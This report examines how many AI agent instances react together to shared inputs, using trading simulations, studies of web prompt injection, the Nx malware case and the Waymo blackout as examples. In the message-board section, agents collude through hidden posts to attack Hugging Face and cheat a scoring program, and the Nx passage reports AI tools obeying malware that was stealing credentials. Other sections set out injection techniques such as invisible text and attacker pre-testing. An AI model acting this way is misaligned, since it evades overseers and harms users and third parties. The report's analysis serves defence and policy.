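The study tested three safeguards that work outside the model. The first lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The second is a fixed rule that freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price drop, without waiting for the model. The third caps the number of shares an agent can hold and stops it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The table shows the average price drop with 400 DeepSeek agents.

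| Safeguard | Fake headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source stopped the false headline completely but did nothing about falling prices. The check also works only if the second source is independent. Several news organizations repeated the Emulex release, so a rule that accepted any second outlet would have let it through. Wang and Saxena simulated a check that failed for a random half of 400 agents, and the market still crashed in 88% of runs. When one outlet copies another, the check could fail for every agent at once.

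The freeze was the most effective safeguard against all three shocks. It doesn't depend on judging whether the news is true, and it stops orders that agents have already decided on. It also causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because Gemini's own trades moved the price more. Requiring a larger price fall to trigger the freeze reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

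The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading. A stop-loss, which many investors use for protection, instead sells when the price falls to a set level. With stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. A stop-loss limits one customer's loss if few others have one, but it is dangerous when hundreds of agents have the same threshold.

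Wang and Saxena tested whether a halt would trap customers in a falling stock when the bad news is true. In their test, the share's value really fell by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their customers ended up worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

US stock exchanges already pause trading after sudden price moves. The Limit Up-Limit Down rule prevents the price of a large stock from moving more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, which lowered the limit too.

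These safeguards look very effective, but every agent in the simulation had them. If only some brokers adopted a freeze, agents at the others could still sell. The simulated traders who know the true value are also always willing to buy when the price falls below it, so the price always recovers when the agents stop. In a real panic, such buyers might hold off.

Conventional trading programs already have to meet some of these requirements. US brokers must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, and European rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all outstanding orders. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without calling the model. Seven of the designs have published code, but none of that code enforces a stop-loss or a holdings limit independently of the model. The code also cannot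 send orders to a broker, so anyone who wanted to trade with it would have to add that function and could add the limits too. However, an ordinary credit limit would probably not stop a mass sale, because each customer is selling only a few hundred shares that they already own.

### Evidence that trading models herd less than people

Some experiments suggest that AI agents could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals, this time using four older AI models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro). Hansen and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives their own views.

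In this experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private hint that is correct 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the hint and follows the majority is herding. In one version, every trader knows there is news about the asset, and following the hint is always the best choice. The models followed it in 61% of their decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, there may be no news, and herding can be profitable. The models followed their hints 97% of the time in this version and the professionals 51%.

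The models never herded in either version. The professionals herded in only about 5% to 6% of their decisions, so there was little herding to reduce. When the models ignored their hints, they usually traded against the majority.

Their independence came partly from mistakenly ignoring the evidence in earlier trades. In one case, the price was 62, and four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its hint, valuing the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. With the earlier purchases taken into account, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was the best choice after either hint. When Hansen and Lee (2026) added guidance on how to maximize profit, the models began to herd. They did so in 47% of decisions, while herding would have been the best choice in 82%. A firm that tunes its trading agents for profit might also cause them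 to herd.

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with the crashes in Wang and Saxena's market. In the herding experiment, traders who rely on their own hints act differently because the hints differ, whereas a headline gives the same hint to every agent that reads it. Luna ignored what the rest of the market was doing, as Hansen and Lee's models did, yet a few hundred Luna agents that read the fake headline caused a crash. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their definition of herding is narrow and leaves out the risk that many firms will rely on similar models.

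The models in the herding experiment are also old, and small changes to the prompt changed their decisions. They followed their hints in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in 51% when the colors were swapped. With the swapped colors, they bought on bad news and sold on good in a quarter of decisions. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when a market is under stress, which is when herding would matter most.

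*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market with only AI agents and found that their trades matched their stated expectations more closely than people's trades do. Some people who believe a bad headline still hesitate or forget to sell, which spreads out the selling. If agents hesitate less, a headline that changes many agents' expectations could lead to more sales at the same time. The paper also suggests that instructions in the prompt could make agents more cautious. The results for the five types of investor partly support this, since one sentence persuaded some agents to hold, but another made Luna sell on falling prices.

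Wang and Saxena cite another study, which found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided about as much independent judgment as 1.4 independent forecasters would. By the formula for the effective number, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.68. Forecasters could be highly correlated because they share accurate information, so this figure alone does not show that they would make a market less stable.

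### Brokers and regulators in 2026

Small investors can now connect AI agents to real accounts. Robinhood launched a service for this on May 27, 2026. CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases* reported that the agent trades from a separate account that the customer sets up for it. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* explains that customers can connect an outside agent such as Claude, are notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood holds customers responsible for all trades and warns that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena.

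On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, a letter with 13 questions about these services (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They warned that agents may make correlated decisions if they have similar training data, favor the same products or "respond similarly to market signals", and that this could increase volatility and add to stress in the market. They did not estimate the size of this danger. Wang and Saxena, whose study came after the letter, tested the last of the three causes.

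FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report. Most of the risks in The Decoder's summary of the report are things one agent might do to its own customer, such as acting without approval or leaking data. FINRA advises brokers to track what agents do and decide where a person should supervise them. The Bank of England was more concerned with the whole market, and warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena.

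Brokers have chosen different limits. According to WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?*, Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. Public, another broker, requires the customer's approval before an agent starts work. SoFi's service follows rules that the customer sets and can first test on past data. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets users limit the size of each trade and the total an agent can spend.

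These measures mainly protect one customer from one agent. A separate account limits how much that customer can lose, and a notification tells them about a sale after it has happened. Neither prevents thousands of agents from selling the same stock in the same few minutes. A limit on the size of each trade could do more, because an agent would have to sell a large holding in several parts. In Wang and Saxena's market, such a limit prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

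## Instructions planted in text that many instances read

Each trading agent decides how to respond to a fake headline, but other texts contain instructions for the agent to follow. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that an AI system reads as data, such as a web page, an email or a code file, and written so that the system obeys it. It is "indirect" because its author never talks to the system, but leaves the text where the system finds it while working for someone else.

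Suppose a hotel owner adds a sentence to the hotel's website telling AI assistants to recommend the hotel above all others. One instance that reads the page is planning a honeymoon, another is comparing conference venues, and a third is checking the phone numbers in a travel guide. The planted instruction applies to all three, whatever their users have asked for, while an invented award on the same page could affect only the first two.

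### Why an instruction can outweigh the private context

Most computer programs keep instructions and data apart. If a letter contains the words "stop counting", a program that counts words adds two to its total and continues. But a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Software can put markers between these parts, and developers can train a model to give some parts more authority than others. The model learns this distinction from examples, so it usually, but not always, follows it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) blame the weakness on applications that mix developers' instructions with outside text without a reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

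In the trucking and trading experiments, private context made agents act differently when it gave some of them a reason to choose something else. People who write injections usually try to remove that reason by instructing the model to drop its current task, as in about 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. If an instance obeys, the tenancy agreement or payroll program in the rest of its context may no longer affect what it does, but if it doesn't obey, the injection may have no effect.

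### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This included 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched every page for them. Many matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches by hand, sorting similar ones into groups. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

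Injections were very rare in the Common Crawl sample. About one page in 124,000 had one, so an agent that opened a million pages at random would come across about eight. Agents don't choose pages at random, but the pages they read most may be safer still, because injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. Job listings and shopping sites were partial exceptions, since even some popular ones had higher rates.

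The true number is probably higher. A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages, in images or in unusual wording. A site could also show an injection only to AI agents, and the archive would then hold a clean copy. Injections may be spreading. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

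Many of the texts are nearly identical. The researchers grouped them by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is an instruction to produce random numbers. Another, on 1,018 hosts, is an instruction to repeat the same string of characters over and over. Instances that read different pages can therefore receive almost the same instruction. Some of this repetition probably comes from the search method, since a search for known phrases is most likely to find similar texts.

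The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make a visitor reveal that it is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
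| Obtain secrets | 13 |

Most of these texts seem meant to defend against programs that collect data from websites. In the Common Crawl sample, the sites' own operators had written 81% of them. If such an injection works, someone gets a useless summary, but many useless summaries have no larger combined effect. The promotional injections are fewer but matter more for joint action, because they could steer many answers toward one product. One website had the same text on 540 pages, with instructions for AI systems to treat the site as the authority on its subject and distrust all other sources.

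About 87% of the injections were invisible in a browser, so people who visit these pages rarely notice them. They were either in parts of the page that browsers don't display or in text that was tiny, covered up or the same color as the background. Injections also tend to stay in place for a long time. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Agents will read a text that stays online for a year at many different times, so it would not normally cause a burst of activity unless something else, such as a news event or a common schedule, sent many of them to the page at once.

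### How often models obeyed

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 with different wording, each on its own page. They asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and read all the replies. The plain-text format contained only the page's words. The HTML format also included the page's code. The raw format added the headers, technical details that a server sends along with a page. The snapshot format was a structured description of the page as a browser displays it.

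The table shows the share of replies that followed the injection and the share of trials that produced no usable answer, usually because the page was too long for the model. The last column converts the first share into the number of instances that would follow the injection if a million instances read a page containing one.

| Format | Obeyed | Failed | Obeying per million reads |
|---|---|---|---|
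| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 39,000 |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 11,000 |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 11,000 |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 2,000 |

Small models that read plain text obeyed most often, 8% of the time. At that rate, 80,000 of a million instances would obey, 40 times as many as with the raw format. Larger models obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time on plain text.

Page code probably helps because it contains clues that an instruction is hidden, such as a font size of zero. When software strips out the code, the hidden sentence looks like any other. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect failed trials, since a model that produces nothing cannot obey. Leaving out the failures raises these rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, but the effect of failures could be larger than this suggests, because small models obeyed most often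 and also had the most trouble with long pages.

These percentages are based on few replies, since only 81 of the 5,200 followed an injection, and the 0.2% for raw responses is about three replies. The plain-text rate might also understate uptake. About half of the injections in the collection were in headers, which only the raw format included. If the 100 test cases contained some of these, the models could not have seen them in the other formats.

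The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, and the small models did so in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

The average rate isn't enough to predict how many instances will act on a text they all read. Each model saw each page only once per format, so the 3.9% rate for plain text is consistent with two extremes. If every injection works on 3.9% of reads, a million reads of one page would lead to about 39,000 acts. If 3.9% of injections work every time and the rest never do, a million reads would probably lead to no acts, but would have a 3.9% chance of leading to a million. The pairwise correlation between two readers of the same page is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and differs between models. Repeating each trial ten times would have given a good idea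 of where it lies.

The models in this test also wrote summaries and had no tools. An agent that can send emails or spend money could do far more damage by obeying, but its software might require approval first. Khodayari and colleagues say that models could be more or less susceptible in longer tasks. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of private context, because every instance had the same short task. An agent that opens a page to find one price might attend less to the rest of the text than one summarizing all of it.

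### One seller's text, many different customers

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing one text against many private contexts. The experiment simulated personal assistants that could read their users' notes or history and make suggestions without being asked. Each decision had three options, such as three travel or software products, with public descriptions of their features and cost. The seller of one option could add text for the assistant to read but knew nothing about the user.

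The injection consisted of instructions for the assistant to keep the seller's option prominent, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. It contained no personal information, so a seller could use the same instructions for every customer. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users. Each of three assistant designs faced 144 decisions with every simulated user, once with neutral text from the seller and once with the injection.

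The injection made users more likely to choose the seller's option in all 18 combinations of design and user model. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in one design, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. The decisions were the same across the three designs, so the software around the model evidently made a large difference. In one design, for instance, the assistant sometimes did not activate, so it could not recommend anything.

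In the trading experiment, a sentence about the customer's goals led some agents to keep their shares, but here details about the customer helped the seller. The assistant could search the user's notes for the reason most likely to persuade that user, so two people might receive different arguments for the same product. Wang and colleagues found that accurately matching the product's features to the user's needs mattered more than adding detail to the proposal. Someone who reviewed these conversations one at a time might see only good personal advice, and the common cause would be visible only in the sales figures.

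Language models played the users in this experiment, and real customers may be harder to persuade. The seller's option always met the user's basic requirements, although in a third of the decisions it was worse than the alternatives in quality and cost. The seller's product was also relevant to a decision the users had to make. The results therefore show that one set of instructions can work on users with different needs, but not that it could divert an assistant from an unrelated task.

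### The Nx attack and the Grok prompt

Nx is a tool for building software, with about 4 million downloads a week. On August 26, 2025, malicious versions of it appeared online and stayed there for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*. They contained malware that ran as soon as a developer installed the package and looked for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Unusually, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025), the malware also tried to get AI coding tools on the victim's computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to help with the theft, and it switched off their built-in protections.

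This gave AI tools on many machines the same kind of request within a few hours. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 366 systems on which the malware had targeted such tools. The tool wrote the requested inventory file on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian concluded that many of the other tools had refused, some explicitly, but did not publish a number. Some may instead have failed for ordinary reasons, such as an expired login.

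GitGuardian also found that 33% of the compromised systems had at least one AI tool. If the 366 systems were that third, an AI tool followed the malware's instructions on about 9% of all the compromised systems. This figure is exposure (33%) multiplied by uptake (26%), as with the recall notice and the guide to tenants' deposits.

Uptake was much higher than the 3.9% for injections in plain text, but the two figures measure different things. The Nx malware gave its request directly to the AI tools, so they probably received it as a command from their user, not as text in a document, as in an indirect injection. The tools had probably also started new sessions, with little of the developer's earlier work in their context. Even under these conditions, about three-quarters of the systems did not produce the file. The victims had tools from different companies, which may explain part of the variation.

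The instruction that made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025 had even more authority, because it was in the operator's own prompt. Nearly every instance therefore read it, but the published examples don't show what share of Grok's replies changed the subject.

An operator's prompt is therefore the most effective place for a harmful instruction, but also the easiest to correct, because one edit removes the text from all new conversations. Nobody can delete an instruction from 1,018 hosts at once, so the companies that run AI systems have to filter it out themselves. Khodayari and colleagues suggest starting with the few templates that account for most injections and treating invisible text as a warning sign. But a filter for known templates would miss new wording, and if many agents rely on the same filter, it would fail for all of them together.

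### Broadcast and spread

All these cases are broadcasts, in which one text reaches many instances directly. The number of instances that act is the number of readers multiplied by uptake, the fraction of readers that follow the instruction. Spread differs because an instance that reads the text passes it on to others, which may pass it on again.

Whether a text spreads depends on two numbers, as it does with an infectious disease. Let m be the number of instances that read each message, and q the probability that a reader passes it on. Each message then leads to an average of

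R = m × q

new messages. The text spreads by itself if R is greater than 1 and dies out if R is less than 1.

Suppose 100 instances each send a message passing on a text they found on a web page. If R is 0.5, those messages lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. When R is below 1, the total is the starting number divided by 1 − R, so an R of 0.9 would give 1,000. If R is 1.5, each round is larger than the last, and the tenth round after the first 100 messages has about 5,800. Growth slows as more of the instances that could pass on the text have already done so. If R starts at 2, it falls to 1 once half of each message's readers have already passed the text on.

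The same probability can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. An assistant that talks only to its user has no way to reach other instances, so m is zero. If each agent can message only one other agent, R cannot exceed 1. On a shared board where a thousand agents read every post, R reaches 2 even if only 0.2% of them pass a text on. With a q of 3.9%, 26 readers per message are enough. (These percentages are the rates for raw responses and plain text, used as an illustration. The summary test did not measure whether models pass instructions on.)

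Most injections on the web aim to reach many readers directly, not to spread from one reader to another. Khodayari and colleagues list the aims of these injections, and none is to make the reader copy the instruction elsewhere. According to Anderson, researchers have studied self-copying injections since at least 2024. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now. Anderson thinks this could be partly because experimenters find it hard to invent ideas that would catch on among agents.

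The two patterns call for different remedies. Removing the original page ends a broadcast, though instances that have already read it may still act. Removing the page doesn't stop a text that agents are already copying to one another. To stop the copying, an operator has to bring R below 1, for example by limiting how many agents can read a message or where agents can write. This can work even if many instances remain willing to pass the text on.

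### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents influencing one another comes from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI after the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

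Any agent that found the board could read what the others had written, and many replied with their own discoveries and requests. On July 11, one agent posted a finding that made the attack easier. METR estimates that participation in the attack then rose quickly, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% of the 533 active at the time.

The agents on the board were not a random sample, so the 90% rate is weak evidence of how strongly the same messages would have influenced the other agents. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Many of the agents that found it had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which gave them a reason to look. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible in this way. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them ever used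 the board.

The rise on July 11 is harder to explain by selection alone, because many of the agents were on the board before the finding appeared but had not joined the attack. But the post may have given them the means to do something they were already willing to do. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that both explanations are partly right. They recognized that the attack was outside their task, but they hoped it would help the group find a way to cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A researcher told METR that training to work with other agents could explain this inclination, but METR did not investigate this.

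OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed environment, giving a random half of the agents access to a board, and comparing how many in each half tried to break the rules. METR's investigators instead had to reconstruct events from about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, so the estimates are approximate.

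The case is also weak evidence about instances with very different contexts. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. All or nearly all had tasks from the same test, and those with impossible tasks shared the goal of fooling the scoring program. METR noticed that agents often understood very short, cryptic messages at once, and suggests that this may be because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. Another company's assistant, helping someone with a tax return, might not have understood the messages.

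Similar boards have since turned up on public websites. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity hasn't been independently confirmed. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when the article appeared. If the other reports are right, they support Anderson's view that agents looking for answers tend to find such boards, and that the boards don't have to be what makes them cheat. But a site that agents already visit for advice would also be an obvious place to plant an instruction.

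## Where the inverter comparison holds and where it fails

The agents on OpenAI's message board influenced one another through what they wrote. Machines that exchange no messages can still interfere with one another if they all depend on the same small group of people. This happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a blackout darkened traffic signals and driverless taxis sent more requests for help than the company's staff could answer promptly. The taxis fall between inverters and language models. Each one responds to its own surroundings, as an inverter does, but its software has to interpret a whole street scene, which is closer to what a language model does with a text.

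### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software first sends a remote employee a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. The company didn't explain why the surge came five hours into the outage. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets shortly before 5 p.m.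 in San Francisco in late December.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo attributes some of them to congestion and other drivers, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, they would have affected at most about 23% of crossings. Uptake, in the sense used for AI instances, was therefore well below 100%. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve the car.

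Only a minority of the cars stalled, but that was enough to cause serious trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, presumably because cars already on the road still had to get off it.

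The city's records probably omit many incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The records also can't be used to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

A modest rise in requests can cause long waits. As an invented example, suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, a car typically waits a few seconds. At 45 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait almost four minutes. Waymo had about 70 such employees on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The real request rates are not public. Markey (2026), a US senator, questioned seven companies and reports that they refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

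Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could make such delays spiral. He also points out that some stalled taxis blocked others, so a car that had its answer might still be unable to move. He thinks a jam like this is hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* also reported a lost connection. In its own explanation, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

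Waymo then sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power outages, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, and an alert warns them when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company says it set up the confirmation procedure out of caution when its fleet was small.

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the outage. But the outage is not among the issues listed in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal that covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologized but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The explanation of what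 went wrong therefore still comes mainly from Waymo itself.

### Inverter, car and AI instance

The table compares the three cases.

| | Solar inverter | Waymo car | AI instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common event | A short circuit on a power line | A blackout that darkens traffic signals | A text, price or planted instruction |
| How differently each unit sees it | The voltage dip is deeper near the fault, while frequency is almost the same everywhere | Each car has its own junction, with its own traffic | The text is often identical, but the rest of the context differs |
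| What turns it into an action | A reading beyond a fixed limit | Doubt about whether it is safe to cross | The model's response to everything in its context |
| How fast the actions arrive | Within a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Over minutes or hours, as cars reach dark junctions | Soon after reading, but instances may read minutes or months apart |
| Who can produce the input | Usually no one, since most faults are accidents | Usually no one, for the same reason | Anyone who can publish where instances read |

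### Similar margins and individually safe responses

Different local readings protect a group only if they give its members different margins, meaning distances from the point of acting. A common event reduces every unit's margin, and the units whose margins were smaller than the reduction act. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an event of size 3 makes 30% of the units act. If they all lie between 1 and 3, the same event makes every unit act, even though no two units are alike.

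Account size did not make trading agents more resistant to the fake headline, but a description of the customer as a long-term saver did. It therefore matters how much of an AI instance's private context is relevant to the decision it is making. Ten pages about a payroll bug don't help an instance decide whether to trust a security notice.

The second similarity is that each unit's response can be sensible by itself. Disconnecting protects an inverter from damage. A car that waits for confirmation avoids driving into cross traffic, and an agent that sells on bad news may save its customer money. All three responses would pass tests of one unit at a time. The harm appears only when too many units respond together for the grid, the remote staff or the buyers in a market to handle.

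This matters for the common safeguard of having AI agents ask a person before they do anything risky. Suppose a bank has 5,000 assistants that transfer a customer to its staff whenever fraud comes up. If a false post claims that hackers have broken into the bank, thousands of customers ask about it and nearly every assistant makes the transfer. Each transfer is correct, but a customer whose account really is being emptied waits in the same queue. The staff might also start approving requests without reading them. No study has yet measured this for AI agents, but Waymo's experience makes it a realistic concern. SFMTA wants robotaxi companies' emergency plans to grow with their fleets, and the same reasoning would apply to the number of people who supervise AI agents.

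Fixing one trigger may also leave others in place. The manufacturer fixed the frequency error after the Blue Cut fire, but the next year a different fire caused brief voltage spikes that shut off solar plants. Waymo's update dealt with dark traffic signals, but its cars contributed to gridlock again on July 4, 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, crews had to tow some cars that had run out of power in the holiday traffic. Information about blackouts would not have kept those cars from running out of power, just as a filter for known prompt injections misses new wording.

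From July 2028, a new California law will require robotaxi companies to tell local authorities the location and condition of their cars during a system-wide failure, according to Engadget. In July 2026, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The examples in its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* involve individual cars, such as ones that drove into emergency scenes, rather than fleet-wide failures.

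### Limits that nobody wrote down

An inverter's protection limits are numbers in its settings, so engineers can use them to simulate a given fault and estimate which plants it would disconnect. Nobody had noticed the frequency error before the Blue Cut fault, but manufacturers could reproduce it once they had recordings.

Developers can also rerun an AI instance on the same context, but each run may give a different answer, so they need many runs to estimate how common a response is or to rule out a rare one. If a model ignores a text in all of n independent trials, the true rate at which it acts on the text could still be as high as about 3/n, since at that rate there is a 5% chance that it would ignore the text every time. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could still be about 0.3%, so if a million instances read the text, about 3,000 could act on it.

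Even this estimate holds only for one model, one wording and one type of context. Removing Obama's name from the old White House hoax changed Gemini from mostly holding to nearly always selling. A model update can also shift the rate. An inverter that passes a test this year should pass it next year if it has the same firmware, but an operator who relies on a hosted model may not control when the model changes.

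Waymo's cars fall in between. Waymo's engineers can decide how readily a car asks for help, and they changed this after the outage, but they presumably can't list in advance every street scene that will lead to a request.

### Inputs that someone wrote on purpose

An attacker can choose every word of a text that AI instances will read, test versions on a publicly available model, and post the best one when it will do the most damage. A short circuit is not timed or designed to disconnect the most inverters. Even someone who damaged a power line deliberately would have little control over the wave that reaches each plant.

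This makes average rates misleading. In an invented example, 95 of 100 planted instructions work on 1% of the instances that read them, and the other five work on 60%. The average is just under 4%, about what Khodayari and colleagues measured when models read injections as plain text. But an attacker who tests all 100 will publish one of the five, and 60% of the instances that read it will follow it. Studies of texts already on the web may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

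Attackers can also adapt to a defense. Grid engineers can plan for a known range of faults, and the line faults in California did not change after manufacturers added a five-second delay, so the delay kept working. But if trading agents start to require two sources, a forger can plant the story in two places. A company that runs AI agents therefore has to expect new texts written to get past its previous defenses.

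### When context reverses the response

An inverter's location determines only whether it disconnects, while an instance's private context can make it take the opposite action on the same input. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini often bought a share that had just fallen, but sometimes sold if the account already had a loss. A customer who has bet that a stock will fall would also want to act on bad news in the opposite way from one who owns it.

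In a market, opposite actions partly cancel. If each agent trades the same amount and 60% sell while 40% buy, the net sale is a fifth of what it would be if they all sold. The inverter comparison leaves out this cancellation, so it may exaggerate the danger for groups of agents with different goals. But many actions have no opposite. No instance can offset another's refund request, and an accurate warning to one customer doesn't undo a false warning to another.

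Context can also help the attacker. In the experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the seller's instructions led assistants to use each customer's own notes to promote the same product. On the grid, local conditions don't adapt a fault to each inverter's weak point.

### Delay and staggered timing

A short delay works well for inverters because the disturbance ends within a fraction of a second, but a false text can keep misleading agents until someone corrects it. After the AP hoax, prices recovered within minutes, so a ten-minute wait might have been enough. The same wait would not help against an instruction that stays on a web page for a year. No experiment covered so far has tested a plain waiting period for AI agents. The closest is Wang and Saxena's ten-minute freeze on orders, which prevented most of the price fall.

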